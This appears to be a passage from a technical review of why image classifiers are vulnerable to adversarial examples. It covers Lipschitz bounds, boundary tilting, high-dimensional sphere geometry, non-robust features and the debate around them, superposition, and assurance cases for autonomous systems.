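The five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The three layers after them had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, cannot enlarge a change. Multiplying the eight bounds gives about 793,000. This product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which rescale values between some of the other layers and have bounds that depend on their settings.

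The average perturbation in the ostrich experiment had a length of about 2.5, so these figures give an upper bound of two million on the change in the final scores. Actual changes are far smaller. To reach the bound, the change coming out of each layer would have to be exactly the one that the next layer stretches most, and no neuron could cancel any of it by outputting zero. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would guarantee that there are none.

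Petersen and Zech state the guarantee for two classes. If a classifier's score is s away from the point where its answer changes, and the bound is L, no perturbation shorter than s/L can change the answer. If s is 10 and L is 793,000, the guaranteed distance is about 0.000013. Changing one colour value by one brightness level moves the image about 300 times that far. They add that a bound for the whole space of images may be very pessimistic, because a network can be much less steep around a particular image than at its steepest.

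The Lipschitz bounds also mean that AlexNet's scores are continuous, though they can be steep. As the perturbation shrinks to zero, so does the greatest possible change in the scores. The 2013 paper's abstract is therefore inaccurate when it calls the functions that networks learn "fairly discontinuous". The label does jump where one score overtakes another, as it must in any classifier with a fixed list of classes.

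### Rare pockets

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the image space. In their account, the pockets are so improbable that a test set almost never contains an adversarial example, but so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to any point on the number line, although a number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. They acknowledged that they didn't know how often adversarial examples occur.

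Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a toy classifier that labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and every rational number wrongly. It makes no mistakes on numbers drawn at random, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. They then asked why training would produce such a strange rule. The 2013 paper suggests only that networks are highly nonlinear.

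Taken literally, the comparison cannot be right. AlexNet's scores are continuous, so every image it classifies correctly with a clear lead is surrounded by a zone, however small, that contains no errors. The evidence from 2014 also counts against tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues found wrong answers in long unbroken stretches. Tiny pockets would also make it unlikely that an image that fools one network would fool another, yet this often happens. The other half of the suggestion, that errors can be extremely rare and still be close to almost every image, is better supported, and it holds in an experiment with spheres described below.

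### A boundary tilted close to the data

Tanay and Griffin accepted that straight boundaries can produce adversarial examples, but thought the linear account was incomplete. The shift an attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the original score does too if the added inputs resemble the old ones, in which case a larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They added a little noise and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers got 2.7% of the digits wrong. Raising that to 99% took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, an average distortion of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

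They also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel on the right about the same weight. Changing its answer requires turning the black half grey and then white, and at that point a person would change their answer too. This is a counterexample to Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples.

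The disagreement is about how fast the original score grows with the number of inputs, n. In the black and white images, every pixel on the right supports the same answer, so the score grows as fast as the attacker's influence. If the weights have no consistent relation to the image, the score is a random sum and grows only with √n. With 150,528 inputs, an attacker can then cancel the score with a perturbation only 1/388 as long as the image. Trained networks presumably fall between these extremes, and the argument from 2014 doesn't determine where.

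Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that photographs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In a simplified case, two classes of points lie on a flat sheet of paper, separated by a line. A classifier has to extend that line into a surface above and below the paper. The surface may stand upright or lean until it almost touches the sheet. It classifies every point on the paper correctly either way, but when it leans, a tiny step off the paper is enough to cross it.

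If a point lies one unit from an upright boundary, tilting the boundary by an angle θ reduces the distance to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.02 at 89 degrees. Real data have some thickness, so tilting lowers accuracy, but often only slightly. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the variance across the sheet is a millionth of the variance along it. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, while bringing the boundary about six times closer.

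Training might tilt a classifier's boundary to fit a few awkward training images, using variations too slight to matter otherwise. Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt of a support vector machine's boundary depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages such overfitting. With a strong penalty, the weights pointed from the average of one class to the average of the other. Weakening the penalty tilted the boundary, so that very small perturbations could change the classifier's answer.

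For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin derive the effect of tilting mathematically and support the link with regularisation by experiment. The extension to deep networks is less certain than either. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. If so, an attacker would have to move along the sheet, making the picture more like another real one. This would fit the finding of Gaziv and colleagues that perturbations from adversarially trained networks change what people report seeing. But tilting cannot be the only mechanism, because adversarial examples also occur on the sheet.

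### Spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a problem simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a gradient attack that could only move a point along its own sphere, so the true label never changed and the point stayed within the data distribution. Starting from a typical point on the inner sphere, the attack found an error at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers trained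 the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

The explanation lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. Any direction through a sphere's center can define two poles. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator between them, with a typical height of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the points on the inner sphere. A 1977 mathematical result implies that these errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. But so little of the surface is near the pole that a cap containing 1% of the surface must extend down to a height of about 0.10, which puts its edge close to almost every point on the sphere.

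Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a limit that holds for every classifier. If a share μ of the sphere is misclassified, then

$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction μ of a bell curve's area lies. It is 2.33 when μ is 1% and 4.75 when μ is one in a million. In 500 dimensions, the limits are about 0.10 and 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the limit on the distance to them. The researchers trained 60 networks of three very different designs, and all came close to the limit.

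The theorem doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable, because it applies only to classifiers that make errors. One of the three designs suited the problem especially well, and with unlimited training data it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points it made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 (394 according to a caption) of the 500 numbers that determined its boundary were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after a modest amount of training.

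Photographs don't lie on spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A sphere extends equally in all directions, whereas the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers treated the 1% of digits furthest out in the direction of greatest variation as hypothetical errors. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits would allow a classifier with that many errors to keep them about five times as far away.

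They also defined a hypothetical set of errors along a direction in which digits hardly vary. The set contained 0.01% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to it was 0.084. This is effectively a tilted boundary. For digits, then, the direction of a classifier's errors matters more than their number, which is closer to Tanay and Griffin's view than to the sphere theorem.

### Photographs occupy almost none of the space

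Other theorems apply even to classifiers with no errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one by Shafahi and colleagues. It treats the set of all possible images as a cube with one dimension per colour value and considers any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

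$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 1,000 for one spread evenly over a thousandth of it. If U is 1,000 and ε is 2.5 (the length of the ostrich perturbations), the theorem covers all but about two images in ten million. If photographs were spread out like this, no classifier could avoid adversarial examples.

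Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how spread out the images in each class are by calculating the volume of the smallest box that contains them all. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. For seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the box's share of the cube was a decimal that starts with nearly 35,000 zeros. This makes U so large that the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The measurement is rough, because the researchers had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed and produced the other images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering those. Even so, the theorem would apply only if the measured exponent in the volume were thousands of times too large.

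A robust classifier for photographs may therefore be possible, but the networks people train become more vulnerable as images get larger. The same researchers shrank their pictures to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, some with defences against attack, on one size each. As resolution rose, the average distortion per value needed to fool a network 90% of the time generally fell. Typical distortions were between a quarter of a brightness level and two and a half levels.

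Tanay and Griffin found the opposite when they enlarged digits, but they used a linear classifier and enlarged small images by filling in the gaps, which adds pixels without adding detail. The newer experiment used deep networks and kept real detail. It supports a connection between dimension and vulnerability that the 2016 experiment had seemed to refute, but not the original explanation for it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how images are distributed or how networks are built.

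Some recent theory suggests that the cause lies in the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights and uses the same family of geometric results as the sphere theorem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its broader conclusion in its title. A network with random weights has not been fitted to any data, so neither overfitting nor the arrangement of the training images can cause its weaknesses. The 2014 arithmetic also works best for such networks, because random weights have no consistent relation to the image.

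*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures the region of image space that a trained network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. The researchers sampled this region by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they estimated that the samples varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 independent directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, which would explain why a picture of a bus is never far from an image that the network classifies as an ostrich.

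They predicted that networks with smaller regions would be harder to fool, and the prediction held across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The most robust still had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the photographs. Some samples from the smallest regions of these robust networks looked recognisably like a horse, a dog or a deer, but nearly all the others looked like static.

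The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method partly builds it in. Random static varies equally in every direction. If a slight change to static is enough to make a network label it "cat", the samples remain almost pure static and their measured dimension will be high. The measured dimension then largely reflects how easily the network's answer changes. The correlation also doesn't show whether shrinking the regions would make a network robust or whether training for robustness shrinks them as a side effect.

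In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a cause of adversarial examples, though they note that researchers still haven't agreed on one. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. An attacker could exploit this interference by slightly activating many features to imitate another. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, a network of practical size, they report only that adversarial training altered superposition, which leaves open whether superposition makes such a network vulnerable.

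## Whether the perturbation carries real information about the wrong class

Networks trained separately often make the same mistake on the same altered picture, as the 2013 experiments with digits showed. This is hard to explain if the errors are accidents of a single training run. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares the networks to hastily written programs that all pass the same tests. Each program will have bugs, but there is little reason to expect the bugs to be the same.

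So the networks probably have something in common that causes the errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that it comes from the photographs, which contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do indicate the class. They argued that a small perturbation can replace one class's pattern with another's. On this view, the change that makes a network label a bus "ostrich" adds a pattern that is also found in real pictures of ostriches.

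### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to rise and fall with the true label:

$$\text{average of } y\,f(x)\;\ge\;\rho \quad \text{for some } \rho>0$$

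It is robustly useful if this remains so when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to every image:

$$\text{average of } \min_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\,f(x+r)\;\ge\;\gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse that relation. If furriness has an average of 0.9 and a permitted change can lower it by only 0.1, furriness is robust. A faint texture might have an average of 0.5 that an attacker can lower by 0.8, to −0.3, so that it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, because the loss depends only on how well it classifies unaltered images.

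### Training a network on the wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They perturbed each training photograph so that this network would give it a chosen wrong class. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value on average.
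3. They replaced the label of each photograph with the wrong class.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

One version of the training set used a randomly chosen wrong class for each picture. The other followed a fixed rule, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". To a person, every picture in both versions looks mislabelled. Someone who learned from the second version would call every bird a cat and get every test photograph wrong.

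The new networks did far better than that. The researchers got similar results on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got a lower figure for the fixed rule, but still well above the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
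|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The argument from these figures has four steps:

1. The perturbations are too small to change what a picture visibly shows, so the visible content gives a new network no useful guide to the new labels.
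2. The new network must therefore have learned whatever it knows about real cats from the perturbations.
3. A pattern learned from the perturbations can help with ordinary photographs only if ordinary photographs contain it too.
4. The new network classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the perturbations contained patterns that really do indicate the wrong class.

The first step is doubtful for random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate the problem with a visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by 0.1. If the labels are random, this feature averages zero in both classes before the perturbation. The perturbation raises it slightly in pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in those labelled "dog", and a new network could learn from that small difference. Goh (2019),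 in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%, in the random version.

This explanation fails under the fixed rule. A dog relabelled "cat" has a value of −0.9 at most, so the visible feature still points strongly the wrong way. The lower figures, 43.7% and 33.4%, are therefore the better evidence.

Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the new network may be copying the old one, since the old network's answers determined both the perturbations and the labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the parameters. They add that if it copies the old network's features instead, those features must work on ordinary photographs, which is what the experiment was meant to show. This reply seems right, but it narrows the conclusion.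 The perturbations contain patterns that one trained network uses successfully, but not every good classifier would necessarily use them.

If networks rely on non-robust features, those features should sometimes cause mistakes even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which adversarially trained networks outperform ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features. Any two classifiers will differ on some photographs, so finding such photographs proves little by itself. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original claim to medical images.

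### Perturbations from which a network learns nothing

Preetum Nakkiran accepted the result but showed that it depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the wrong class. To get a dog classified as an airplane, for example, it might make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a real clue to the class "airplane", so other networks will respond to it as well.

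Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to remove such clues. He trained ten more networks for the same task and searched for perturbations that made the attacked network give the wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. In the table, "visible content" means labelling a picture by applying the rule to what it shows, such as labelling an ordinary picture of a bird "cat".

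| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling | Answers that follow visible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 8 brightness levels per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

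His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a network trained on them learned to call birds cats. The perturbations evidently contained almost nothing that indicates the wrong class in ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this with their own version, in which perturbations designed not to transfer cut the accuracy after relabelling from 62.0% to 11.3% for random labels, and from 33.4% to 7.8% for the fixed rule.

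Nakkiran also built a task that, by any reasonable definition, has no non-robust features. The network must tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when he stopped training after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

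He also considers the 2019 definition empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real photographs and differs only on slightly altered ones. For example, "furriness, except on images that no camera would produce" would count as a useful, non-robust feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such artificial cases, but argue that their experiment rules them out. An attack on such a feature would change only its meaningless part, so a network trained on the resulting images would fail on ordinary photographs. The relabelling experiment is therefore stronger evidence than one would expect from the definition alone.

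They answered the rest of Nakkiran's critique by saying they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing every bug would still leave some vulnerability. This claim is weaker than the title of their paper, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict it. They also said that networks trained under the fixed rule learn the hidden patterns more readily than the visible content. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary attacks support this under the Euclidean limit (33.2% against 27.3%), but the order is reversed under the limit on each value (23.7% against 40.4%).

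Both kinds of perturbation exist, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how often an ordinary attack produces each. They attacked one network and measured how far the same perturbation shifted the answers of four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. They counted a perturbation as mostly a quirk of the attacked network if the shift was less than a tenth of the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. By this standard, 64.3% of successful attacks exploited quirks when each colour value could change by one brightness level. The share fell to 39.6% at three levels, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight.

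These figures may exaggerate how different the two kinds are. In 2013, enlarging the perturbations made them transfer better without changing their pattern, so a low score may partly mean that a perturbation is small. But Crawford and colleagues found a difference even between perturbations of the same size, with a limit of 16 levels. They cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures slightly, as they had done with photographs during training. Pictures from the ordinary attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those designed not to transfer. For the latter, the network usually returned to the right label.

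The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model to have parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It reduced the share of quirks at one brightness level from 64.3% to 27.8%, but manipulating shared features still took a change of about the same size. Adversarial training made the required change roughly four times as large.

### Whether the features are useful outside one kind of training

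Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it helps a network learn from labelled pictures. By that definition, a meaningless mark added to every picture of a cat would be useful, because it would help a network learn the label "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that a real feature should also be useful to networks trained in other ways, including ways that don't use labels.

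Li and colleagues used a different set of altered pictures, also designed by Ilyas and colleagues. To make one, a program starts from an unrelated photograph and adjusts it until a trained network's second-to-last layer gives nearly the same outputs as it does for, say, a cat. If the network was trained in the ordinary way, the result still looks like the starting photograph, but it gets the label "cat". Li and colleagues trained networks on such pictures by four methods. One used the labels, one learned to recognise differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same picture, one learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and one learned to remove noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary photographs.

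For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the ratio was 64.5% for the method that uses labels but 14.1% for the method that removes noise. For CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four methods was 30.7%. When the features came from an adversarially trained network instead, the worst ratio was 79.1%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Their results don't undermine the relabelling experiment, which concerns classification with labels, because a faint pattern may predict the label very well and still be of little use for filling in missing parts of a picture. But the results are evidence against the idea that any competent observer of the photographs would use these patterns.

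They also help to explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. This fits the idea that attacks transfer when networks use the same faint patterns, although five architectures is a small sample. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. So transfer depends on the training task as well as the training photographs.

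Adversarial training makes networks more alike in the input changes they are sensitive to. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers of different architectures remain sensitive to similar changes, and that a simple attack transfers among them about as well as one designed to transfer.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse of their main experiment. They made pictures that matched the outputs of an adversarially trained network, hoping to keep only robust features, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, this network's robust accuracy was 42.2% when each value could change by three brightness levels, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original photographs. At eight levels it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.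 Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. Changing the pictures therefore gives some protection, but it doesn't determine which features a network will learn from them.

### Shapes in averaged perturbations

If perturbations contain information about classes, people might be able to see it once the noise is averaged out. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, again averaged the perturbations that 270 networks gave for the same photograph. They used ten copies of the photograph for each network, with slightly different noise added to each copy, which gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph. The averages show recognisable outlines, such as those of a shark or a tree frog.

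The researchers brightened the averaged perturbations for 200 photographs and showed people only the perturbations, not the photographs. Each person chose from 20 classes. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scorer in each of four groups of twelve, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations classified 56.0% of them correctly.

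However, the right answer in this test was the class of the original photograph. The attacks aimed at any wrong answer rather than a particular one, and their average perturbation is roughly a negative of the object in the picture. Adding it lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the object. The viewers therefore recognised what the attack was removing, and their success does not show whether it was also adding signs of another class. Menn and colleagues do describe added features from another class, but mainly in attacks that aim at a chosen class.

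The visible shapes appear to affect the networks' predictions. When the researchers kept only the part of the perturbation that lay within the object's outline, the average accuracy of four networks fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. With only the part outside the outline, accuracy was between 60.6% and 69.0%.

A perturbation made with a single network still looks like noise. The network that identified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations identified only 5.5% of the single-network ones, which is close to guessing. Averaging keeps what the networks have in common and cancels what is peculiar to each. It can therefore reveal a faint shape in the individual perturbations, but it can't show how much of a perturbation's effect comes from that shape. An attacker normally uses one network or a few, so most adversarial examples contain a lot that nobody can recognise.

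### Features that share neurons

Superposition, in which features share neurons, is another possible explanation for why single perturbations look like noise. Gorton and Lewis proposed it as a cause of adversarial examples. The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension. The paper makes no firm claim about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

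A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, which define a point in n dimensions. Suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap. The network reads feature j by measuring how far the point lies along direction v_j. If a_i is the strength of feature i, and every direction has length 1, the reading is

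$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small in ordinary photographs because most features are absent from any one picture, but an attacker can activate many at once. For example, if 200 features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the ostrich reading, as much as a fully active ostrich feature. The perturbation would look like noise because those 200 features have nothing to do with ostriches. Small effects add up as in the linear account, but across features instead of pixels.

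Gorton and Lewis tested this on networks that had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, networks stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

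Sparse autoencoders provided an indirect measure of superposition in ResNet-18. These additional networks try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained versions, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an attack with many gradient steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The one-step fast gradient sign method, which is also effective against many networks, raised it only to 128, so an attack can evidently work without a large increase in active features.

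Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which the true label of an altered input is always known. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at each size they tried, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. Adversarial examples appeared when the network had fewer dimensions than classes.

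The researchers also calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by following the gradient pointed almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. This is less impressive because the network is linear, and the best attack on any linear network is its gradient. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise cautions that the attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

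In their experiments, networks with different starting parameters arranged independent features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features followed one common pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. In this task, regularities in the data made separately trained networks overlap features in the same places.

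Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on photographs, and narrowed the layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack that turns "truck" into "car" would affect the scores of the other classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. The 2-dimensional layer is an extreme case, and that network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional one. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, robustness to attack in these transformers stayed low and roughly flat. The amount of overlap therefore seems to have affected what an attack looked like more than whether it succeeded.

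*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network like that of Gorton and Lewis 30 strong and 70 weak artificial features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones and scaled the attack to the size of the whole input. In the sparsest data, the attack was about five times the size of an active weak feature, so a network could hardly have kept the weak features. The experiment therefore illustrates the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that it operates in image classifiers.

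*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. The number of features can increase when the task is simple for the size of the network, and falls only when the network has little spare capacity.

### How far the explanations compete

The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for non-robust features, and neither the linear account nor the geometric ones predict its result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can explain it too, because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful on ordinary photographs. This explanation works only if the new network's features overlap in much the same way as the old one's. Stevinson and colleagues produced such matching overlaps in an artificial task and found consistent overlaps between classes in their transformers, but they didn't run the relabelling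 experiment.

Quirks of a single network best explain the attacks that fail on other networks and stop working after the picture is slightly cropped or rotated. Superposition explains why a perturbation that changes "truck" to "car" also disturbs the scores for horses and ships, and offers a reason why the perturbation looks like noise.

These explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict their labels, a network stores those patterns in limited space, and the attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't necessary. Ilyas and colleagues similarly allow that some adversarial examples may be bugs that don't rely on predictive patterns.

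Researchers disagree about whether fragility belongs to the pattern or to the way a network stores it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern that a small perturbation can reverse is fragile in any network that relies on it, so the only remedy is to stop using it and accept some loss of accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer. If they are right, giving a network more room to store patterns should make it more robust without giving any up. This worked perfectly in their artificial task, but their image classifiers remained easy to fool.

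## The adversarial domain in safety assurance

To decide whether an image classifier is safe to use in a car, an engineer needs to know not only why adversarial examples exist but also which inputs the classifier may receive on the road and how it will classify them. Engineers set out their answers, and their reasons for believing them, in an assurance case.

The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for people who work on systems whose failure could cause harm, defines the term "adversarial domain" in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022). An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, for example that it is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, and the arguments and evidence for that claim. Engineers often call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety.

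Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers build such a case when part of the system is a trained model. The engineers work out how each trained component, such as one that detects pedestrians, could contribute to an accident, give it its own safety requirements, and test whether it meets them. The resulting claims hold only within the operational design domain, meaning the conditions they designed the system for, such as certain roads in certain weather. Dstl adds that engineers should look for evidence against their claims by trying to make the system misbehave. If they find none, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

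### Sorting inputs by how they reach the model

No test can include every input. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives the example of a model that accepts greyscale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels. The number of possible pictures has 157,827 digits. Nearly all are meaningless static, so testing a random sample would reveal little about how the model behaves on a road.

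Engineers therefore have to choose their test inputs and justify the choice. With ordinary software, they can break a broad requirement into precise ones and test each. This is harder with a trained model, Dstl explains, because much of the requirement exists only as labelled training pictures. Nobody has a rule that gives the right answer for every new picture, so engineers can't generate thousands of tests and mark them automatically.

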